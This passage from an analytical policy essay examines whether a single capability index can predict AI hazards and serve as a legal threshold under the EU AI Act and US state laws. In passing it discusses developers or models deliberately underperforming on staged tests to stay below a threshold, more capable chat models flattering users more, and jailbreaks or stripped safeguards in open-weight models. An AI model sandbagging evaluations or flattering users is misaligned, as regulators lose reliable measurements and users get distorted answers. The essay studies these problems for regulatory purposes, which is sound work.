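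All of this works only if the reference models remain available to run on each new battery for as long as the threshold is in force. Some tests also rate models by comparing them with each other, so every new entrant can change the ratings of the old ones. AA-Briefcase, one of the office-work tests in the Intelligence Index, rates models this way. Raschka, who lists the index in an online gallery of model designs, notes that the official total uses frozen ratings for it.

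## Whether one index predicts other tasks and hazards

Even if a regulator settles on a battery, a scale and a reference model, the resulting index is of little use in law unless it predicts something outside the battery. Legislators mainly worry that a model that can answer graduate science questions might also be able to break into a computer network or help someone make a weapon. There is fairly good evidence that an index predicts performance on other ordinary tasks. The evidence that it predicts hazards is patchier, and much depends on whether the danger lies in what a model can do or in how it tends to behave.

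### Forecasting strong models from weak ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components to forecast model performance, a method the 2025 study for the European Commission later took up. Developers usually forecast by training a few models of the same design at different sizes and extending the curve, which is expensive and gives them only three to five points. Ruan and colleagues instead used the scores of 77 published models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in these scores, and the first three together for about 97%.

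They then predicted performance on a different task with this equation:

expected score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's positions on the three components, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. Fitting the curve to weaker models' results on the task gives the weights β and the constant a. Putting a stronger model's three positions into the fitted equation then gives a forecast for that model. In most of the tests, the curve was fitted to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and its forecasts were checked against 30 models trained with more compute.

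Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, "emergent" because small models fail at them almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. The components predicted the stronger models' scores well, and much better than training compute did. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues also published forecasts for models that didn't exist yet. That September they checked the forecasts against 20 new models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B, and report that they held up. This is more convincing evidence than a good fit to existing models.

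The evidence is thinner for agents, which act over many steps instead of answering a single question. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models' results to predict the best models' scores on two collections of agent tasks, and the predictions were close. But they could test the predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection, and only GPT-4 for the other.

These forecasts also had two advantages that a legal index lacks. First, their weights changed with the task, whereas an index uses one set of weights for everything. Programming scores, for example, counted heavily in predicting agents' performance. Second, the forecasters already had weaker models' results on the task they wanted to predict, so the method can't forecast a hazard that nobody has tested.

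The later paper *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, moves further away from a single number. They argue that ordinary benchmarks have limited predictive power because performance transfers poorly between very different tasks. They rate each question's demands on 18 scales and build an ability profile for each model. With 15 models and 63 tasks, comparing demands with profiles predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained on the questions themselves did, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

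### Predicting work from tests

*One Capability or Many?* applies a stricter test to recent models. Zhu calls four of the paper's twelve benchmarks economic because they imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of models' work on professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench v2.1 requires models to complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, models use software to help a simulated customer while following company policy.

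Zhu set four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, with numerical thresholds:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| That factor follows release date | Date accounts for at least 30% of its variance | 50.5% | Yes |
| Removing the date trend shrinks it | A drop of at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points | No |
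| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | Only one factor kept | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Clear overall gain, and a gain on most of the four | Gain on all four, clear on three | Yes |

The near miss in the third row means very little. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, and the drop was 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one setting of each model. Zhu also admits that the threshold came from a misreading of another researcher's thesis, but he did not change it.

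According to Zhu's records, he saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data. He made the plan public only later, and acknowledges that his file timestamps are weaker evidence than public registration would have been.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. He tested every prediction on models he had left out of the fitting. A plain average of the eleven standardised scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores. Three factors accounted for 81%, and release date and model size alone accounted for 46%.

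An average that predicts 77% of the variance still leaves a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If it predicts that a model will score one standard deviation above the mean on a hidden benchmark, the actual score could plausibly be between 0.1 and 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Using three factors narrows this range only slightly. Either method can separate strong models from weak ones, but a borderline model would still need to be tested on the benchmark itself.

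The first of the study's three factors, used alone, predicted only 11% of the variance. This low figure is probably due to the scoring formula, not to general ability being a poor predictor. The three factors overlap heavily, and the formula removes from each factor's score much of what it shares with the other two. Most of the general ability lies in that overlap, which the plain average keeps.

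Whether three factors predict better than one average depends on the prediction method. They did better with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores, and worse with two tree-based methods, which use a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a model is above or below a certain score. Three factors raised the mean squared error of the tree-based methods by 0.23 and 0.18, but lowered that of the best linear method by only 0.037. The linear results are more credible, because the tree-based methods also did worse with the single average and 96 models are few for such methods. But Zhu's plan hadn't specified a method, so the last "yes" in the table is less certain than it looks.

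### Why one factor can be enough for one test and not for another

Parallel analysis can miss a modest second ability when benchmarks correlate strongly, which may be why it found only one factor even though three predicted better. A hypothetical set of six work benchmarks and six academic ones shows that such an ability can still improve predictions. Suppose benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.84 and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.74, values chosen to resemble Zhu's data. The first component then accounts for 80% of total variance.

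The second eigenvalue is 1 + 5 × 0.84 − 6 × 0.74, or 0.76, far below the cut-off of 1.57 in Zhu's data, so parallel analysis would keep one factor. Now hide one work benchmark and predict it with a linear method:

| Predictor | Share of variance predicted |
|---|---|
| Average of all eleven other benchmarks | 77% |
| Separate averages for the five work and six academic benchmarks | 81% |
| Average of the six academic benchmarks only | 63% |

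Separating work benchmarks from academic ones helps predict a hidden work benchmark because the other work benchmarks predict it better than the academic ones do. In Zhu's data, three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. The improvement therefore comes from some structure in the set of benchmarks that an average discards, and isn't evidence of a special economic ability.

The bottom row matters most for a regulator. Zhu hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three could still help predict it. A hazard that the battery doesn't cover has no related benchmarks there to help. In the invented example, removing the related benchmarks lowers the predicted share from 77% to 63%. Zhu calls hiding all four economic benchmarks at once the sharper test, but didn't run it. Real hazards may also have less in common with ordinary benchmarks than office work does.

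### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous behaviour

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow general capability. Their title refers to presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They took 26 chat models, computed the first principal component of twelve capability benchmarks, which accounted for 71% of the variance, and correlated the models' positions on it with their scores on safety benchmarks. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse on safety:

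| What a higher score means | Benchmark | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Less knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |
| Less knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |
| Less knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP | −0.81 |
| Less repeating of the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Less harmful conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
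| More resistance to jailbreaks | Three methods of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Less social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Better recognition of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |

The top three rows suggest that an index could serve as a warning. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. More capable models had more of this knowledge, much as they knew more about other subjects.

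These correlations may be lower among the models that a regulator would have to tell apart. Ren and colleagues' sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which were among the strongest published models of the time. If the spread of general capability were half as large and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.88 would fall to about 0.67. All of these models are also at least two years old.

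Developers can also deliberately change how dangerous a model is without changing its general index much. They can use training to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and WMDP is partly a way to measure how well that works. A model that lost only this knowledge would be less dangerous but have nearly the same index. A small model with extra training in hacking could be more dangerous than its index would predict.

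Knowledge is also only part of what someone needs to cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much models help people in practice. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus. Benchmark scores don't include this comparison between people with and without a model, although more capable models presumably tend to help more.

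The middle rows of the table concern behaviour. The correlation for sycophancy is −0.67, strong enough to be useful for prediction, and the more capable models flattered their users more. But this relationship reflects how companies trained chat models at the time. A company could change it by training its next model to disagree more readily, without making the model less capable.

Resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, correlated only weakly with capability. It depends on the safeguards that a developer adds. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). The altered copy may have nearly the same capability index as the original, but it is far easier to misuse.

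Ren and colleagues found it hard to guess from a benchmark's subject whether its scores would correlate with capability, and they recommend that designers of safety benchmarks report the correlation. For example, two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, correlated very differently with accuracy on the same test. The correlation was 0.96 for one standard measure, because its formula partly rewards accuracy, but only 0.20 for another.

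### General and cyber trends in 2026

An index that stands in for a hazard should also rise with it over time. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. AISI's cyber results have been less steady. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, "substantially exceeded" both trends.

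A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need. It estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

Steady growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the cyber time horizon can describe the same progress, which makes it hard to tell whether cyber ability is improving faster than general ability. The ECI is measured in points, while growth in the cyber horizon is measured in doublings. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals rises in a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, so Epoch AI takes logarithms of time horizons before comparing them with its index. At 4.7 months per doubling, the cyber horizon doubles about 2.6 times a year, or once for every 5.5 points on the ECI.

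ECI could still track cyber ability despite the break in the cyber trend, because each extra ECI point may not lengthen the horizon by the same percentage. If points near the top of the scale correspond to larger jumps in cyber ability, a steady rise in the index would produce an accelerating cyber trend. The spacing of ECI points depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, so it can't show whether this happened.

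The new models were also too strong for AISI's tasks to measure fully. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI can therefore tell that the models did better than the trend, but not by how much. It said in May that it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or an isolated jump.

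A model's measured horizon also depends on how many tokens (small pieces of text) it may use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the research firm Lyptus in which raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million more than tripled GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon, from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus required only 50% reliability, so its hours aren't comparable with AISI's.

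A fairer comparison uses the same kind of scale for cyber and software tasks. METR, a research organisation, estimates time horizons for software tasks in general. From METR's data, AISI calculates that the horizon at 80% reliability has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos Preview, and every 4 months with it. The model changed the software trend only slightly, which is some evidence that it was unusually strong in cyber, although the tests use different tasks and somewhat different sets of models.

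AISI's later results don't suggest that progress in cyber has slowed. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a simulated company network that AISI took five months to design, build and secure. A model solved the network the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. The network had no human defenders, so these results don't show that a model could successfully attack a well-defended company. AISI said it saw no sign of the acceleration slowing.

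Different tests of cyber ability can also give conflicting results. AISI's narrow tasks each test particular skills, such as finding a flaw in a website, while its cyber ranges are simulated networks that require a long series of steps. The Decoder reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro performed at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks. On a range, it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model fails there because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, though both kinds of failure matter when assessing the danger.

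### Using an index as a screen

An index could still help a regulator decide which models need a specialised test. How well this works depends on how closely the index correlates with the hazard and how many models the regulator is willing to test. Suppose there are 1,000 models, both measures follow a bell curve, and the regulator wants to find the 100 most hazardous:

| Models sent for a hazard test | Of the 100 most hazardous, found if the correlation is 0.88 | Found if it is 0.67 |
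|---|---|---|
| Top 100 on the index | 65 | 44 |
| Top 200 | 88 | 66 |
| Top 300 | 96 | 79 |

If the regulator set the threshold where it expected the danger to begin, it would miss a third of the most hazardous models even with the stronger correlation. With a lower threshold, it would find nearly all of them but would also test many harmless models. With the weaker correlation, it would miss about a fifth even if it tested three models for every one it hoped to find.

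Screening models with a general capability index suits hazards that depend on general skill, such as knowledge of dangerous biology or the ability to find flaws in software. The index poorly predicts how readily a model refuses harmful requests, and it will tend to miss models built for one dangerous purpose. In those cases, a regulator would need other reasons to order a test, such as the data a developer used or the removal of safeguards.

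The regulator would also have to decide when to test again. After AISI reported on Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

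## A proposed EU threshold, worked through

The European Union's AI Act already allows for a capability index. It puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable models, which it now identifies mainly by training compute, and it lets the European Commission add benchmarks. In 2025, three outside experts proposed a single index for identifying these models and tried it on 33 models. They published the full table of scores, so anyone can check which models would be over the threshold and how easily that changes.

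### What the AI Act provides

All developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have some duties under the Act, such as writing technical documentation. They have more if the model is classed as posing "systemic risk". According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the relevant articles, they must then also test the model, including by attacking it themselves, assess and reduce the risks it poses to the Union, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Developers of open-source models in this category also lose an exemption from some of the documentation duties.

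Whether a model falls into the category depends largely on whether it has high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities at least equal to those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition is relative, so the bar rises whenever somebody releases a better model. It doesn't name any task that a model must be able to do. It also leaves open how many models count as the most advanced, and the bar is much lower if twenty count than if two do.

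The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two ways a model can enter the category. Either the model has high-impact capabilities according to appropriate technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, so compute serves as a proxy for the legal criterion. A model trained with less compute can also have high-impact capabilities, and its developer would then have the same duties. But without an agreed test, it is hard to say which models below the threshold qualify. A capability index could provide that test.

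The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the criterion, or after it becomes clear that the model will. The developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A low index score might support this argument but probably wouldn't be enough, because the developer has to show a lack of risk, not just a lack of capability.

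The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 13*. They are the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations, reach in the EU market, and the number of end users, and the annex gives them no weights. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed, but only if they give new reasons.

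Article 51 also requires the Commission to use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, to change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. The evidence on prediction suggests that a general index might meet this standard for capabilities but would be unlikely to meet it for risks that depend on a model's behaviour or safeguards.

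### The compute threshold in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the 10^25 FLOP threshold unchanged. The amendments gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, but as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains, they didn't suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. As of December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to change the threshold.

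Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, and that it hadn't committed to doing so. The threshold dated from 2023, and tens of models were expected to pass it within months. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. On that evidence, the Commission was more likely to change the compute figure than to write a capability test.

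The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

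A better measure of capability wouldn't satisfy everyone. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) criticize the reference to the "most advanced" models, because less advanced ones can also cause large-scale manipulation or discrimination.

### The 2025 proposal

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan so far for an index under the Act. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published it in October 2025 as one of six studies by outside experts. It gives its authors' opinion, not the Commission's. They claim only that their method can identify high-impact capabilities, and leave open whether it is suitable for classifying models as a systemic risk.

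The method uses PCA, following Ruan and colleagues. The regulator keeps a table of many models' scores, takes the weights from the first principal component, and sets the threshold at the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the regulator to choose that model on legal, policy and risk grounds.

The proposal calls for widely accepted benchmarks, for instance ones that more than 100 papers cite or that developers use to present new models. Each should measure general capabilities or test a skill that the others don't. The questions should be public if developers are to test their own models. The suggested rough limits are $1,000 to run each benchmark and three days for one skilled person to set it up.

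Some of these requirements conflict. A benchmark takes time to collect citations, and by then the best models may already score near the maximum. Public questions can also end up in training data, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest the regulator could keep some questions hidden.

The proposal would require removing saturated benchmarks, but it defines saturation very strictly, since the three most capable models must all score within one percentage point of the maximum. Hobbhahn and colleagues think HumanEval may well be saturated, yet the three highest scores in their table are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so it would not count as saturated under this definition. They would let the regulator lower the maximum for a benchmark if some of its official answers are wrong.

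They suggest six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Content | Saturated? (their view in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions with ten options | Possibly almost |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Clearly not, in February |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems | Apparently not, in February |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Plausibly, by May |
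| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of 500 tasks | Repairs to real software | Not discussed |
| MLE-bench, "lite" version | Machine-learning engineering | Not discussed |

The last two benchmarks test agents and are expensive to run, so the proposal uses only part of each. But a score from 50 tasks is imprecise. If a model can do half of all such tasks, its score on a random 50 will typically be about 7 percentage points too high or too low, compared with about 2 points on a random 500.

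To save money, weak models would take only some of the tests. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The others would take GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage would take the remaining benchmarks and get an index value. The percentages are illustrative. Of the 33 models in the study's own table, 19 would stop after MMLU-Pro and three more after the next stage, if missing either minimum is enough to end testing. The remaining 11 include every model at or above the study's illustrative threshold.

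The stages also make cheating easier. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 72% on GPQA Diamond. Without the stages, getting below the illustrative threshold by failing questions on that benchmark alone would require a score under 17%, which would be conspicuous because guessing earns about 25%. With the stages, o1-preview would only have to score below 65% on MMLU-Pro, where it actually scored 81%.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards against deliberate underperformance. Developers would be barred from training on the test questions to raise or lower their scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose those who do. The regulator would specify in detail how to run each test. If the regulator got substantially better results than the developer with the same methods, the regulator's results would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect reputation to deter cheating, because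 customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model. This is plausible for benchmarks that developers advertise, but less so for older ones that customers no longer look at.

Every six months, the regulator would revise the benchmarks, the testing instructions and the threshold. The new threshold should fall between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. Someone therefore has to decide which models are the most advanced before setting the threshold, even though the index was supposed to help with that decision.

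As the threshold rises, some older models would fall below it and no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. The Act is less clear about how they would leave the systemic-risk category. Article 52 lets developers request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model, but it has no similar procedure for models that entered the category because of their high-impact capabilities.

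### The worked example

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried their method on 33 models and the first four benchmarks, leaving out the two for agents. The resulting formula takes scores as fractions, so 73.5% becomes 0.735:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model. GPT-4o scored 0.735 on MMLU-Pro, 0.439 on GPQA, 0.476 on MATH and 0.902 on HumanEval. The formula gives 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25 = 0.98. With unrounded weights the result is 0.99, which is the proposed threshold.

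GPQA has the largest weight in the formula only because models' scores on it vary least. When the scores are standardised, each of the four benchmarks has between 23% and 26% of the weight. As in Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, PCA has produced very nearly a plain average. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version with equal weights, which they think loses very little. In their table, a plain average of the four percentages puts the same models at or above GPT-4o as the weighted formula does.

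The first component accounts for 69% of total variance and the second for 18%. A share of 69% is not especially high for only four benchmarks. By the formula for equal correlations, it implies an average correlation between benchmarks of at most 0.59, compared with 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data and 0.79 in Zhu's.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested robustness by removing benchmarks and using Kendall's tau to measure how much the ranking changed. Tau is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. It was 0.91 to 0.93 after they dropped one benchmark and 0.80 to 0.88 after they dropped two. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so dropping one benchmark reversed 18 to 23 pairs and dropping two reversed 31 to 53.

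They also removed 20 of the 33 models at random, and the average tau was still 0.98. This is less impressive than it sounds because removing models mainly changes the weights, and most sets of positive weights rank models similarly.

Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although they call the analysis preliminary and say it has known issues. They report only how well the ranking holds, not how many models move from one side of the threshold to the other.

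### Which models cross the line

The calculations from here on use the published scores but don't come from the study. On the full index, nine models score at or above GPT-4o's level: GPT-4o itself, o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B.

The next table shows how many models match or beat GPT-4o on each benchmark alone, and how many do so on the index when that benchmark is missing and the other weights stay the same:

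| Benchmark | On this benchmark alone | On the index without it | Change from the full index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7 | 11 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini enter |
| GPQA | 13 | 10 | Mistral Large enters |
| MATH | 14 | 8 | Qwen2.5-72B leaves |
| HumanEval | 5 | 10 | Mistral Large enters |

The number of models over the threshold depends much less on the choice of benchmarks when a regulator uses an index instead of a single benchmark. Using one of the four benchmarks puts between 5 and 14 models over the threshold, while using an index of any three puts between 8 and 11 over it. Across all versions of the index with three or four benchmarks, 8 models are always over the threshold, 22 are always under it, and 3 are over it in some versions and under it in others.

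For those three, the result depends on their strengths and weaknesses relative to GPT-4o. Because GPT-4o's own score is the threshold, the −5.25 cancels out, and what matters is how far a model is ahead or behind on each benchmark, multiplied by the weight. Here are those contributions for four models near the threshold:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.13 | +0.31 | +0.32 | −0.16 | +0.34 |
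| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| Mistral Large | −0.10 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.27 | +0.02 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Dropping a benchmark means subtracting its column from the total. Mistral Large is behind GPT-4o on three benchmarks and well ahead in mathematics, so removing any one of those three puts it over the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B is over the threshold only because of mathematics. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash, which seems clearly over the threshold at +0.34, would be over by only about 0.03 without GPQA and 0.02 without MATH.

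A real regulator would recompute the weights after dropping a benchmark. This would probably make little difference here, because weighting the remaining standardised scores equally produces the same four lists of models.

With only two benchmarks left, the results vary much more. With MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, 6 models score at or above GPT-4o, while with GPQA and MATH, 13 do. Those 13 include Llama 2 7B, a small, old model whose mathematics score is almost certainly wrong.

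Chance could also move a model across the threshold, even if the benchmarks stayed the same. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and each correct answer adds 0.0165 to the index. Mistral Large got 83 right and needed four more to pass GPT-4o on the index. On another 198 questions of the same difficulty, its number of correct answers would typically differ by about seven, so a gap of four is well within the range of chance.

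Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how noise affects the ranking by adding random errors to all the scores. With the smallest errors they tried (a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points), tau was 0.97. But errors of that size would put Mistral Large ahead of GPT-4o about 39% of the time, and on average about one of the 33 models would move to the other side of the threshold.

The choice of reference model affects the result even more than the choice of benchmarks. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the reference, only four models would be over the threshold, and with o1-preview only two. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The proposed method would work with any of these models, and the Act's phrase "most advanced" barely narrows the choice.

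### Broken runs and missing scores

Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a mock example with many known failures. In the most striking one, DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. It scored 7% on GPQA, far below chance. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, which ranks fifth in the same table.

Other rows look doubtful too. QwQ-32B, another model that writes long chains of reasoning, scored below 3% on three benchmarks but 80.5% on HumanEval. Llama 2 7B supposedly scored 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview, but scored 8% on MMLU-Pro.

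Hobbhahn and colleagues also filled in a few missing scores with estimates, without marking them. Both Llama 2 models have a score of 0.393 on GPQA, which is presumably an estimate. It equals the other 31 models' average score and isn't a possible score on 198 questions.

None of the suspicious models is near the threshold, so correcting their scores would affect the borderline cases only through the weights. R1 itself, however, might well have been over the threshold if the test had worked. In the staged procedure, its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the testing at once. The proposed safeguards mostly address developers who want a low score, but here the researchers ran the tests themselves and had no such motive. A regulator would also need to look for implausibly low scores from otherwise strong models.

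### What has become of the six benchmarks

The suggested battery soon became outdated. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and withdrew it as a measure of coding ability in February 2026, four months after the proposal came out and before the first six-monthly update would have been due. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index as saturated, although Hobbhahn and colleagues had thought it clearly unsaturated in early 2025.

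They already had doubts about HumanEval and expected MMLU-Pro to saturate soon. Their own table showed o3-mini at 95% on MATH level 5, which left later models little room to improve. Of the six benchmarks, only MLE-bench showed no sign of a problem in the study and had no later withdrawal of this kind, but the worked example didn't include it.

The published formula would therefore be of little use for today's leading models, whatever threshold the regulator chose. A perfect score on all four benchmarks gives an index of 4.90, and o3-mini already had 3.11 in early 2025. A model with 95% on every benchmark would get 4.39 and one with 97% would get 4.60, even if they differed greatly on harder tasks.

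## The case for and against a capability index in law

Lawmakers in the United States have avoided the problem of outdated benchmarks by defining the most advanced models by training compute instead. They reserve the heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Whether a capability index would work better than training compute depends partly on the index's faults and partly on how many of those faults training compute also has.

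### What the American statutes measure

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

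New York and Illinois use the same two figures. New York's RAISE Act originally also included a minimum training cost and a provision for distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one. An amendment removed both, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repeats California's definition almost word for word. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says a common state model is emerging. A draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, has the same definition, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*,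 an article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation.

California came close to using benchmarks in 2024, in a bill called SB 1047. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces how the definition changed between versions:

| Measure | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked), reporting rules | More than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
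| SB 1047, May 2024 version | More than 10^26 operations, or enough compute to expect similar performance on common general benchmarks |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million, or a fine-tuned version of such a model above lower limits |
| SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations |

The benchmark clause of May 2024 asked whether a model could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. It named no benchmarks, and nobody had released a model trained with that much compute by the end of 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a hypothetical one. Maldonado gives Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first such model. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the clause with the minimum training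 cost. The clause would have extended the law to models that reached the same performance with less compute, whereas the cost condition could only remove models from the law's scope.

None of the state definitions uses a single capability index. Capabilities matter at the next stage, where each law requires large developers to set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. These hazards are specific, but the threshold provisions don't prohibit a company from using a general index to decide when to test for them. AISI's cyber results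 also come from tests of a specific hazard. The EU proposal does use a single index, but it has no legal force.

### What an index would add

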